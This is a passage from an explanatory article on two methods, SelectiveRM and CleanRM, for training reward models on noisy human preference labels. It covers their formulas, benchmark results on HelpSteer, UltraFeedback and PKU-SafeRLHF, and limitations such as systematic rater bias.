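C(i, j) = ‖z(i) − z(j)‖² + ℓ(r(i), r̂(j))

The first term is the squared distance between the two replies in a numerical representation of their meaning. The second is the usual training penalty for the difference between the label r and the prediction r̂. Ordinary optimal transport matches every label. SelectiveRM matches only a fraction κ of them and leaves out those for which the two terms add up to the most. Suppose nine of ten nearly identical replies are labelled good and one is labelled bad, and the model predicts that all ten are good. No nearby reply has a prediction close to the bad label, so at κ = 0.9 the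 learner leaves that label out and trains on the other nine.

The tests used HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF, the three datasets with the fewest flagged labels. Pan and colleagues converted the ratings into good and bad labels, then flipped 20% of the training labels and left the test labels unchanged. They measured accuracy by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average label. Compared with training directly on the noisy labels, SelectiveRM raised R² from 0.087 to 0.308 on HelpSteer, from 0.395 to 0.461 on UltraFeedback, and from 0.642 to 0.772 on PKU-SafeRLHF. The strongest of 15 existing noise-correction methods came close, with 0.275, 0.456 and 0.752.

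They then trained language models with these reward models and asked another language model to judge whether the replies to harmful requests were safe. On one standard test, HarmBench, a Qwen2.5 model's safety score rose from 0.727 to 0.745.

Pan and colleagues argue that real errors depend on the item, but they introduced errors by flipping labels at rates that depended at most on whether the label was good or bad. These flips are scattered among correct labels, so they are easy to recognise as outliers. If most raters favour long replies, the mistaken labels will agree with each other, and the correct ones may be the outliers that SelectiveRM discards. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the method may fail when noise resembles a systematic pattern, but they describe this as an adversarial scenario, and ordinary human bias could produce the same pattern. SelectiveRM could also discard the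 labels of a minority of raters who consistently differ from the rest.

### Using a few clean labels

A learner can't work out error rates that vary from item to item from noisy labels alone. If 68% of labels favour a reply, the true preference could be 68% with no errors, or 95% with a flip rate of 30%. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, therefore assumes that a small share of the labels is known to be correct.

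Suppose the learner knows that a reply's label flips from good to bad with probability μ and from bad to good with probability ν. Let ℓ₁ be the training penalty if the true label is good and ℓ₀ the penalty if it is bad. When the recorded label is good, CleanRM replaces ℓ₁ with

((1 − ν) × ℓ₁ − μ × ℓ₀) / (1 − μ − ν)

A similar formula covers bad labels. If both flip rates are 10%, a good label contributes 1.125ℓ₁ − 0.125ℓ₀, and a bad one contributes 1.125ℓ₀ − 0.125ℓ₁. A truly good reply has a good label 90% of the time and a bad one 10% of the time, so its average contribution is

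0.9 × (1.125ℓ₁ − 0.125ℓ₀) + 0.1 × (1.125ℓ₀ − 0.125ℓ₁) = ℓ₁

This is what the learner would have used if it had known the true label. But the correction makes the training signal more variable as the flip rates rise. At a flip rate of 39%, a good label contributes 2.77ℓ₁ − 1.77ℓ₀, so each label has a large effect and the learner needs many more labels to average out the errors.

CleanRM estimates the flip rates by training a second network to predict μ and ν for each reply. It uses these predictions to estimate the reply's true label, then uses optimal transport to match the estimates to the clean labels of similar replies. It trains the second network to make this match as close as possible.

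The tests used the same three datasets as before, with 5% of the training labels kept clean. To make errors depend on the reply, Pan and colleagues trained a separate reward model on the clean data and used its predictions to decide how likely each label was to flip. The table gives R² on clean test labels:

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
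| CleanRM with one flip rate for all replies | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.286 | 0.458 | 0.769 |
| TrainRef, the best existing method that uses clean labels | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

Assuming one flip rate for all replies helped, but much less than estimating a separate rate for each one. On UltraFeedback, R² stayed above 0.47 with a flip rate of 20% and only a fifth of the clean labels. The language models trained with these scores also improved more than in the SelectiveRM tests. On HarmBench, a Qwen3 model's safety score rose from 0.665 without correction to 0.794 with CleanRM.

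These errors are more realistic than random flips, but they came from a model and depended on features that another model can learn to recognise. Human errors may depend on things that the text doesn't reveal, such as whether the rater was tired or knew the subject. The method is also designed for labels on single replies, and Pan and colleagues leave extending it to comparisons for future work. None of these tests shows how well it would do on HH-RLHF, where the labels come from comparisons and nobody has a clean set to check against.

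A clean set is also harder to define when raters disagree. Pan and colleagues suggest building one from expert labels or from several labels for each reply. They illustrate item-dependent noise with two replies to someone who needs support, one offering practical help and the other sympathy. They call both replies appropriate, but treat a preference for sympathy as an error if the true preference is for practical help. If the experts who supply the clean labels prefer practical help, CleanRM will learn to correct the labels of raters who preferred sympathy.
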